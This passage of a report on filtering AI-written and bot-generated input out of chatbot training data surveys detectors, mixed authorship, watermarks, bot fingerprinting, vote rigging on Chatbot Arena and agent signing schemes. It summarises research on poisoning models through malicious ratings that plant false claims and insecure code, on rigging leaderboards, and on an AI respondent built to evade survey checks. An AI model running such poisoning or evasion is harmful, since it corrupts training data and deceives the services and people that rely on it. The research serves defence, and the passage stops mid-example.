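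The best newer detectors may have largely stopped mistaking non-native speakers' English for machine-written text. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. They report that GPTZero, after an update, flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays. But these figures come from Pangram's developers, and essays are much longer than most chat messages.

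Open detectors' error rates vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts by non-native writers, supplied by an editing company where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and 93.1% for a classifier based on the RoBERTa model. Binoculars missed most of the AI text in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, so its low false-positive rate is less impressive than it looks.

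Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers and didn't adjust the detectors for these manuscripts, so they couldn't measure how much of the error came from writing in a second language. They compared each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. If the detectors had a general bias against non-native English, editing would have lowered both rates.

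A developer therefore can't assume that a detector is fair, or that any bias runs in the expected direction. The developer needs to measure false positives separately for each group in its own data, because consistent errors bias what later models learn.

### When a new model appears

Nakajima and Mizuno designed their main experiment to measure how detectors' performance changes over time. They took 4,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and had each of the 23 model versions reduce them to key points, then expand those into new abstracts. They then trained classifiers on the results, always allowing a false-positive rate of 1%.

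A classifier trained on the model version it was checking typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, they caught 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. A classifier trained in the same way had caught 99.2% of rewrites by Meta's previous model.

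Changes in vocabulary seem to explain much of why a classifier trained on one version of a model works less well on another. The more the two versions' word frequencies differed, the worse the classifier did, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. When a new model comes out, a developer can generate a sample of its text and compare word frequencies before deciding whether to trust the old detector.

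Detectors can fail on older models too. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that runs next year's detector over this year's stored chats therefore has to check that it still detects text from this year's models.

Running 23 classifiers side by side to cover every version caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When Nakajima and Mizuno raised the thresholds of the 23 classifiers to bring false flags down to a similar level, the combination still missed a sixth.

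General-purpose models used as detectors may lose accuracy more slowly over time. Desai and colleagues tested some on 200 newer stories, which people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training cutoff. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction.

Users can start pasting a new model's text within hours of its release, and an online learner may train on it the same day, before anyone has updated the detector.

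## Messages written partly by a person and partly by an AI

A detector that can only label a message "human" or "AI" has no suitable label for one that a person and an AI wrote together, such as Ana's complaint, in which ChatGPT worded her own request.

### Five mixed messages

A job applicant types "make this less stiff" above a 250-word cover letter that ChatGPT drafted. A bank customer writes an email in his second language and has an AI correct it before he sends it to the bank's chatbot. A student asks one chatbot to write a prompt for another and submits it without reading it. A programmer changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 5 in code that an AI wrote. A teacher dictates "school trip Thursday, packed lunch, no nuts", an AI expands her note into a letter to parents, and she reads the letter and pastes it into a chatbot for translation.

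| Sender | Author | Endorser | Evidence of wishes | Evidence of human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Applicant (request), ChatGPT (letter) | Applicant, for the request | Wants a less formal letter | The four typed words |
| Bank customer | Customer, with AI corrections | Customer, at least for the meaning | Nearly the whole message | His choice and order of points, but not his grammar |
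| Student | AI | Student, for the general purpose | The topic, at most | None |
| Programmer | AI, except for one line | Programmer | Wants a shorter time limit and accepts the rest for now | One line |
| Teacher | AI, from the teacher's notes | Teacher | The three dictated facts, and more weakly the rest | None, unless the log includes the dictation |

Word counts are a poor measure of how much a person contributed to a message. An AI wrote 98% of the words in the applicant's message, but the other 2% are the request the chatbot has to answer. Likewise, the one line the programmer changed is better evidence of what she wants than all the lines she left alone.

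A person's endorsement of an AI's edit can also be weak evidence that the text says what they meant. Suppose the bank customer wrote "I am missing a payment", meaning that money hadn't arrived, and the AI changed it to "I missed a payment". He approved the correction because he didn't recognize the difference in meaning, so the bank's log now contains a message stating that he failed to pay.

The student's prompt may include a request for a comparison table and a 500-word limit because the AI guessed that he would like them. If many users submit such prompts unread, a model that learns from them could overestimate how much people like tables.

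### How common mixing is

The best-known measurement comes from paid work done about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and human ones from an earlier version of the task, then applied it to 46 new summaries.

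The classifier labelled 46% of the new summaries as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 33% at a threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects this choice of threshold. Sampling error widens the range to between 20% and 61%.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the rate of language model use among crowd workers at around 30% when they had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

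These figures are out of date, and they are weak evidence about chat. The workers had reason to use a chatbot because summarising an abstract is tedious, a chatbot can do it easily, and they earned more by finishing sooner. Someone asking a chatbot for help has no such reason to have an AI write the question.

Chat users often bring existing text with them. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change text the user supplied, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write something new. This doesn't show who wrote the supplied text. But each edited version that ChatGPT returns has mixed authorship, and the user may then paste it into another company's chatbot.

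There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the text in users' chat messages came from an AI. An obvious place to look is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of a million conversations collected by offering users free access to ChatGPT in return for the transcripts. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that editing text was a common task in these conversations, which means many messages probably contain a draft.

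An estimate from WildChat would still be hard to apply elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy users dominate the dataset and that it doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. If 10 of 1,000 people each send 100 AI-written drafts and the other 990 each type one message, about half of all messages contain AI text, although only 1% of people sent any. In a later version of the dataset, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found huge spikes in daily activity, much of it not conversation, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

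Counting pasted passages also wouldn't show how much of the text came from an AI. *WildVis* (2024) revisits a study of journalists who gave WildChat's chatbot existing articles to paraphrase. The journalists hadn't written those articles, but other people may well have.

### Finding where the AI takes over

Thai and colleagues distinguish mixed texts that can be divided into human and machine parts from texts in which the two are entangled. The applicant's message is easy to divide, but the bank customer's email is entangled because most of its sentences contain his ideas and some of the AI's words.

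When a text divides into human and machine parts, a detector can look for the boundary between them. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which 30 teams tried this. Each text began with human writing, which made up at most half of it, and a language model wrote the rest. The teams had to identify the word where the model took over. They trained their detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers continued by ChatGPT, but the 11,123 test texts also included student essays and continuations by other models.

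*DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024) explains that the score was the average distance, in words, between the predicted and true boundaries between human and AI text. The winning team combined several language models and missed by 15.7 words on average. The organisers' baseline missed by 21.5, and only 11 teams beat it.

An error of 16 words might not matter in an essay, but it matters here because the applicant typed only four. A boundary placed 16 words too late would credit him with the letter's opening, and one placed at the start would label his request as machine-generated. A paste record would give the exact boundary.

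The competition also assumed a single switch from human to machine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real texts can switch several times or be revised by either the person or the AI.

### Scoring how much an AI changed

EditLens scores how heavily AI has edited a person's text. Its developers, most of them at the company behind the Pangram detector, had language models edit human texts from before 2022 using 303 instructions. They measured how much each edit had changed the text, for example by comparing the embeddings of the two versions, and trained a model to predict that measurement from the edited version alone.

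To test the distance measure, three experienced readers looked at 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and judged which version the AI had edited more. Agreement among the three readers and the distance measure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. Its score on a related measure fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on workplace emails, a kind of text missing from its training data.

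Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) independently tested EditLens on 273,420 AI-edited versions of 980 human texts in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best version of EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts. At those rates, if an AI had edited 100 of 1,000 messages, the detector would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so a third of its flags would be wrong. Light edits are harder to catch. The tests also covered longer English texts, such as encyclopedia articles and stories, not conversation.

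EditLens was worse at telling edited text from generated text. A simple classifier using 14 features of style did better on that task, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 against 0.85 for EditLens. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words than human ones. Editing barely increased the variety and slightly reduced the evenness. It mainly lowered the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of". A detector trained only on generated text may therefore miss edited text, because the two differ from human text in different ways.

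A single score also hides where the changes are. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the share of words that an AI affected, *Q*, from the average strength of those changes, *M*. The overall amount of editing is

*S* = *Q* × *M*.

If an AI lightly corrects 60 words of a 100-word message, each with a strength of 0.2, *S* is 0.12. *S* is also 0.12 if a person writes 88 words and the AI adds a closing sentence of 12 new words, each with a strength of 1. In the second case, a developer could remove the AI's sentence and keep the other 88 words exactly as the person wrote them.

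MixDetect gets its training labels by aligning each human text with its edited version. Words that survive count as unedited, replacements get a higher edit strength the more their meaning in context differs from the original, and added words get the maximum. The trained detector takes only the finished text as input. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, it ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. That can point to a heavily edited passage but is too weak to determine the origin of individual words. Its estimates of edit strength are less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.38 for replaced words.

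Deleted words get no label because they aren't in the finished text. If an AI cut Ana's complaint about her kettle from 300 words to 100 and kept only her own phrases, every remaining word would be labeled as hers, even though the AI had decided which parts of her complaint the shop would see.

None of these scores reliably shows who wrote the first draft. When professional editors revised AI-written texts, the EditLens score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. The score rises when an AI edits a human text, so a score in the middle could come from a person's email that an AI polished or an AI's email that a person rewrote.

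### Keystrokes as ground truth

A record of the writing process can show the order in which the person and the AI contributed. The CoAuthor dataset contains keystroke-by-keystroke logs of people writing with suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The logs show whether the person or the model wrote each stretch of text and how it was later changed. Researchers can use them to test detectors on texts that people wrote with an AI, instead of texts that a program assembled.

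Veselovsky and colleagues used keystrokes in this way. Workers typed five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier, at its stricter threshold, labelled all five as human. Another 13 involved pasting but shared less than 10% of their text with the original abstract, so the workers had probably pasted them from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of those 13. Both results support the estimate, though five typed summaries are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

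### Watermarks on text that a person wrote

A watermark may not avoid the uncertainty of these scores. Anthropic warns that Claude's mark can also appear on text that Claude only proofread or translated.

The mark is stronger when the AI chose more of the words. The following figures are for 200-token messages under the green-list scheme described earlier, with 65% of the AI's own words green and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the AI corrects 10 tokens and copies the rest, z averages 0.2 and the detector flags about 2% of messages. It flags about 42% if the AI replaces half the tokens, and about 97% if the AI translates the whole message. Claude uses a different scheme, but the pattern should be similar.

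The detector would therefore usually treat the bank customer's corrected email as unmarked. If he wrote in Spanish and had the AI translate, it would nearly always flag his message, even though he had decided all of the content. The detector could not distinguish his message from the student's unread prompt. A bank that discarded all marked messages would lose complaints from customers who need a translator, and its next model would learn less about their problems.

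### Does approval make the text human input?

One view is that a text becomes human input when a person adopts it. People have long signed letters that a secretary drafted, and readers take those letters to express the signer's wishes. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to some published text. According to *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest no longer applies after a genuine, documented review by someone legally responsible for the publication.

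Excluding assisted text would exclude people who depend on assistance, such as those who write in a second language or find typing difficult. It could also remove useful content. When researchers asked crowd workers not to use AI, the workers' summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

The opposing view is that approval doesn't turn an AI's wording into evidence of how people write. A customer who approves a sentence accepts it, but she might never have written it herself. Suppose that 5% of customers would use the phrase "reach out" unprompted, that an AI puts it in 60% of the messages it drafts, and that 40% of customers use the AI. The phrase then appears in

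0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%

of messages. Every customer may have read and approved the text, yet a model that learned from it would use the phrase more than five times as often as people do. (These rates are invented, but the crowd-work study did find that AI-assisted answers were good and unusually alike.) The phrases that the AI displaces are lost from the data, and those include the rare ones that model collapse removes first.

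The two views conflict only if a developer has to accept or reject the whole message. A person's approval is a strong reason to treat the text as evidence of what they want, provided that they read it and could judge it, which a chat log rarely shows. The case against treating the wording as human is also strong. A developer can act on both views by letting the model read an assisted passage for context while excluding its words from the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

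Sometimes a person's preference is about the wording itself. If an applicant asks an AI for three versions of his letter and keeps the warmest, his choice shows which tone he prefers, even though he wrote none of them. A developer could learn that preference by comparing the version he kept with the two he rejected, without treating any of the three as an example of how people write.

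## Detecting bots and automated agents in live interaction

Ratings and clicks contain no text to examine, and a bot can send a message that a person wrote, so a service has to look at how visitors connect and behave to find automated senders.

### What traffic counts measure

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, counted 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 as automated. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of all web traffic in 2025 was automated. Both companies sell protection against bots, and there is no standard way to count bots.

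Neither figure measures chat messages or ratings. Much automated traffic comes from crawlers, which download pages without typing anything. The security firm HUMAN Security attributes 67.5% of AI-driven traffic to crawlers that collect training data. Suppose 100 customers each load ten pages of a shop's website while one crawler loads 1,350. The crawler makes 57% of the requests, but people may still send every message to the support chatbot.

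HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, though a growth rate doesn't show how common these agents are now. Their input is much more likely than crawler traffic to end up in a training stream.

### Network and browser fingerprints

Before loading a page, a browser usually opens an encrypted connection with a message that lists the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists. If a visitor's software identifies itself as Chrome but sends the list of a simple download tool, it is probably a script. The request headers that follow can contain similar contradictions. *Whose Agent Are You* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports such contradictions in two open-source agents, AutoGen and Browser Use.

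Code on a web page can read the visitor's screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. In the *FP-Agent* study, seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was easy to recognise because its browser always reported a single font and 13 processor cores.

A classifier using only browser fingerprints reached an F1 score of 0.82 at telling the agents apart from each other and from the students. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each group that it correctly identifies, and a perfect score is 1. Most errors were mix-ups between three agents that ran on the researchers' own computers. On the same Mac, all three had the same fingerprint because it described the Mac rather than the agent.

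Delegated agents can be hard to detect for the same reason. If Ana's browser agent runs on her laptop, the shop's server receives her fonts, screen details and home IP address. None of the students' fingerprints matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers, and nobody ran an agent on those.

The researchers also switched on Cloudflare's free protection against AI bots. It fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

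### CAPTCHAs and attention checks

A CAPTCHA is a task that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photos that contain traffic lights. AI agents can now solve some CAPTCHAs, and commercial services solve them for a fee. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would show only that a person was there at that moment, and that person could then leave the rest of the conversation to an agent.

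A CAPTCHA before every rating would make a bot more expensive to run. It would also discourage people from rating answers, and those who persisted might not be typical users.

Online surveys often include attention checks, questions designed to catch respondents who don't read properly. In 2025, Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that he had built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. Westwood designed it to avoid detection, so the result shows what is possible but not how many survey answers already come from machines.

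### Timing and pointer movements

Most agents don't yet imitate people in this way. In *FP-Agent*, the students moved the pointer in continuous paths, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the spot it clicked. Some agents pasted their text or filled in the whole field at once. The agents that normally typed averaged about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

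A classifier trained on this behaviour reached an F1 score of 0.9994. The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task that was missing from the training data. Adding the browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop that trains a detector on its checkout page therefore can't assume it will work as well in the support chat.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues combined network data, request timing and behaviour on their own test site. Their classifier identified people, traditional crawlers and six kinds of agent with 100% accuracy. These signals complemented each other. For example, the agents from Anthropic and Google made almost identical connections but used the mouse and keyboard differently.

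Other researchers have tried to identify the language model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of agents running on 14 models. Their classifier depended heavily on the harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes.

| Study | What the classifier told apart | Best conditions | Harder conditions |
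|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | Seven agents and people | F1 of 0.9994 from behaviour | F1 of 0.63–0.80 on a new task |
| Kang, Jeong and colleagues | Six agents, people and crawlers | 100% accuracy | F1 just over 0.60 after three requests |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, among visitors already known to be agents | F1 of 0.45–0.96, depending on model and task | Near chance with a different harness |

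Training on data from both harnesses raised the F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random pauses between actions also weakened the classifier, but retraining it on sessions with such pauses largely restored its performance. Knowing which model produced a session could help a developer judge the risk of subliminal learning. But new models appear often, and the classifier was much less reliable at recognising when a session came from a model it had never seen.

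These accuracy figures come from test websites, not from services with millions of users. All the people in *FP-Agent* were undergraduates, so the study can't show how often a detector would mistake people who dictate messages or navigate by keyboard for agents. Phones usually have no mouse pointer to track.

Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot detectors mistakenly blocked, in part, 7% to 15% of real traffic. If 5% of a site's visitors are bots, and its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of people, it will flag 45 bots and 95 people out of every 1,000 visitors. About two-thirds of its flags will be wrong, and a training pipeline that discarded every flagged session would lose more human sessions than bot sessions.

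### Account history

An account's history can contain much more evidence than a single session. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, designed a test for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The test calculates how probable an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user:

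L = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*,

where each *p* is the probability of one vote. It then simulates many ordinary voting histories and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them are as improbable.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B 80% of the time. An account that picks B in nine of ten such comparisons is highly suspicious, because an ordinary user would pick B that often only about once in 240,000 cases.

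An attacker who wants to raise one model's place in a public ranking can use that ranking to vote like everyone else except when the model appears. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them votes differently from real users. Larger alterations make such accounts easier to catch but make the published ranking less accurate.

The test can also flag honest people with unusual preferences. Losing a few of them may not matter much on a leaderboard, but dropping them from training data would remove some of the evidence that people's preferences differ.

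### Coordination across accounts

An operator can also spread its activity over hundreds of accounts, each with an unremarkable history. The service then has to look for traits the accounts share, such as wording, creation dates, network addresses or the subjects they rate.

If one rating in 10,000 normally concerns a particular brand of kettle, the service would expect about five among 50,000 ratings. Receiving 200 in one evening would not be a coincidence, but it might have an innocent cause, such as a television report about kettles catching fire.

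Repeated wording is equally ambiguous. The repeated openings in WildChat, for example, mostly came from people using the site as a free API. A popular browser agent could also word thousands of unrelated customers' requests the same way, making the customers look coordinated. If the shop deleted those requests as duplicates, it would lose real complaints.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Chatbot Arena has been a useful test case for what happens when false votes get past these checks. It converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a user prefers the first is

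*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

Developers often use the same formula to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, so false preferences could also affect the chatbot.

Huang and colleagues simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 false votes and about 18,000 requested comparisons. Moving it to first place took 3,127 false votes and about 206,000 comparisons. The attacker had to request far more comparisons than it cast votes because the favoured model appeared in only a small share of them.

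False votes can raise a model's ranking even when that model isn't in the comparison. If model B ranks just above the favoured model, a vote against B can push it below the favoured model, whichever model B is compared with. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 rigged votes raised models by about ten places on average when the attacker also rigged comparisons that didn't include the favoured model. When the attacker rigged only those that included it, out of the same number of comparisons, the gain was about four places.

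In a later simulation with about 100,000 votes, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes. It also showed that strategic votes can be honest. Someone who asks questions only in a language that one model handles especially well will raise that model's rank by voting honestly. A test for improbable votes may not flag these votes.

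All three studies used simulations, and in early 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### Defences against vote rigging

Min and colleagues tested three defences. The first suspended accounts that kept making the same choice, which removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack but could miss an attacker who varied the choices. The second, the probability test from Huang's team, detected only 20% of attacks once the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes. Adding those votes reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

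The third defense discarded votes for a model that was unlikely to win. It doesn't depend on identifying accounts, so it works even when an attacker uses many of them. But the broader attacks still raised a model's rank by at least six places under the strictest setting, which discarded any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning.

The same filter would seriously distort training data. If 75% of people prefer answer A and 25% prefer answer B, it would discard every vote for B and make the preference for A look unanimous.

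Defences can also make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, mostly for software that recognises which model wrote an answer. They estimated that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per interaction, or almost $40,000 for the 18,000 interactions needed to move the fifth-placed model up one place.

This defence may fail if the attacker can recognise a model by its watermark. A company that watermarks its model's text could therefore more easily vote for its own model.

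When Huang's team studied Chatbot Arena, the site already used Cloudflare's bot protection and limits on voting, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Logins make each new account more expensive, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. None of these measures would stop an attacker who hired enough real people to vote.

### False claims planted through ratings

Ratings can also teach a model a particular false claim. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as ordinary users do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which came from the attacker.

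Some of the false claims were about an invented African animal called a wag. The share of false answers to multiple-choice questions about such inventions rose from 5% to 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a standard check before release would probably have missed the change.

The effect of malicious ratings depended more on their number than on their share of the data. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings had a clear effect even when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false headline 73% of the time with this mix, compared with 34% with no malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the malicious ratings all push the model towards the same claim, while ratings on other subjects do little to counteract them.

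The distortion from a script that accepts every code suggestion shrinks as more people use the product, but the effect of a targeted attack may shrink much less. If a bot sends 1,000 ratings that favour one claim and a detector removes 90% of them, the remaining 100 might still be enough to change what the AI learns about that claim.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the planted claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. After training on the original mixture with 200 malicious examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended programming answers.

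The researchers describe the effect as comparable under a second training method, but their figures for it are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. They tested only small models, and commercial developers may have filters that would catch such ratings. Still, insecure code is a worrying exception, because a coding assistant normally writes answers instead of choosing them from a list.

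### Hostile people, hostile bots and delegated agents

Even perfect bot detection would miss hostile people. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, designed to learn from its conversations. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of people, so a filter that removed only bots would have let most of the attackers through. Some of the worst posts simply repeated what users had told Tay to say, and Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show how much Tay had learned.

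It is a mistake to treat every automated sender as hostile. Suppose Ana's browser agent asks a shop for a refund on her faulty kettle, and a rival manufacturer uses the same agent to send invented complaints about the same model. Both agents connect the same way, jump to the same button and fill in the form at the same speed. Imperva warns that legitimate and malicious automation now use the same systems and interfaces.

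Behaviour can reveal which software sent a message, but not why someone told it to. Suppose an agent sends two complaints about a broken kettle, the first for Ana, whose kettle is broken, and the second for someone with no broken kettle. Fingerprinting may identify the agent, and perhaps the model behind it, but even a better detector wouldn't show which complaint is true.

Message volume is only a rough guide. An agent that checks every ten minutes whether a kettle is back in stock sends 144 messages a day for a single shopper. A careful attacker might send the same number of false complaints, each from a different account.

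The shop has to look for evidence outside the session. It can check whether Ana's order number exists, whether she paid for the kettle and whether she sent it back. A cryptographic signature could also link the agent to a real customer, although that customer could still lie. A company running a general chatbot often has no such evidence. If an agent asks the chatbot to explain a tax form, the company usually can't check whether anyone needs to fill one in.

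Even when a request is genuine, the rest of the session may not reflect the person behind it. Ana may not have seen the conversation, so the shop shouldn't treat the agent's rating, reading time or button choices as her reaction.

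## Signed agents and proof of personhood

A service can ask visitors for proof of what they are instead of guessing. An AI agent can sign its requests with its operator's key, and a person can present a credential that software couldn't have obtained alone. Both are stronger evidence about the sender than typing speed, but they don't show who wrote the words.

### How an agent signs its requests

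Suppose Ana's browser agent runs on its operator's servers and submits her complaint about the kettle to the shop's chatbot. It sends an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser uses to load a page or submit a form. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a general way to sign parts of such a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies this method to agents, in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth.

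The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed web address. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the shop's domain name, the public key's address, a creation time and an expiry time. It then adds three headers, which hold the signature, the list of signed parts and the key's address. The shop fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

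A basic signature doesn't cover the complaint itself, so anyone who obtained a copy of the signature could reuse it on the same site with a different message until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can prevent this tampering by also signing a hash of the message, but the draft doesn't require it. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, raised the broader concern that HTTP Message Signatures may not be secure enough for this use, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

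A training pipeline should record the result of the signature check when the request arrives, because operators replace their keys and remove old ones. Meunier and Major distinguish three results: verified, invalid, and unverified because the shop couldn't get the key. If an operator's website is down for an hour, requests from all of its agents may be unverified, which is no reason to suspect them.

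### Who signs, and what a signature leaves out

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, chartered the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. The group was due to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but the main one became an official working-group draft only on 1 September. IETF's *webbotauth usecases* (2026) reports some disagreement over the group's scope.

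Companies have started using the scheme anyway. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that ChatGPT Agent signs every request, though the header that names the browser can look like ordinary Chrome. A shop that read only that header could mistake the agent for a person.

Google signs some of its agents' requests using Web Bot Auth, a scheme it calls experimental. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says major bot-detection services and content delivery networks, which sit between visitors and many websites, support the scheme. Search Engine Land reports that Google still advises sites to check network addresses and browser names as well.

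A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that a customer authorised it. A spammer can publish a key and sign every request, then move to a new address when sites block the old one. Most spammers presumably won't bother, since they can leave their requests unsigned.

Meunier and Major stress that the recipient of an unsigned request can't tell what sent it. The sender could be a person, a bot or an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the scheme. Agents on users' own computers are likely to go unsigned, because an operator that installed its private key on every customer's laptop would risk someone copying it. These agents are also the hardest to recognise from a browser fingerprint.

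The scheme is therefore best at labelling cooperative agents, which would otherwise contaminate the human part of a training stream without anyone meaning harm. Suppose people send 800 of 1,000 messages, signed agents send 120 and unsigned automated senders send the other 80. Setting aside the signed messages raises the human share of the rest from 80% to 91%. The remaining 80 messages are the ones whose senders had no wish, or no means, to identify themselves. (These numbers are invented.)

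A signed request may contain human writing. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. If Ana dictates the complaint word for word and the agent just enters it, the shop receives her words with the agent's signature, which identifies only the sender.

The signature also does not connect the agent to Ana. The IETF group excluded end-user authentication, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification. In one of their examples, a woman's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

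### Credentials for bots that don't want to be named

Once every bot identifies itself, a site can block individual bots, including those of small companies or competitors. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative. An organisation called an anchor vets a bot's operator, perhaps by checking that it is a registered company, and issues a credential. A site can then verify that the bot has a credential from that anchor without learning which bot it is.

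The site can still limit how many requests each credential makes, but it can't track an individual bot's behaviour or blocklist that bot. This loss of detail could matter for a training pipeline, because "a bot approved by this anchor" doesn't identify the model that wrote the text and so is little help in judging the risk of subliminal learning. If an anchor also issues credentials to people, the label may not even separate people from bots. The proposal is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had little security analysis.

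### Privacy Pass

Similar cryptography already lets people avoid repeated CAPTCHAs without being tracked. In Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, an issuer, or a separate attester that it trusts, checks the client (the user's browser or phone), for example with a CAPTCHA or by confirming that the request comes from a genuine phone. The issuer then gives the client signed tokens, and the client presents one to a website (the origin) instead of solving a puzzle.

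The issuer signs each token without seeing it. One version uses RSA, an encryption and signature method based on remainders. In a toy example, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can undo this by raising the result to a public power, 3.

Ana's phone picks a random token, 5, and a random "blinding factor", 2. It multiplies the token by 2³ and sends the issuer the result:

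5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.

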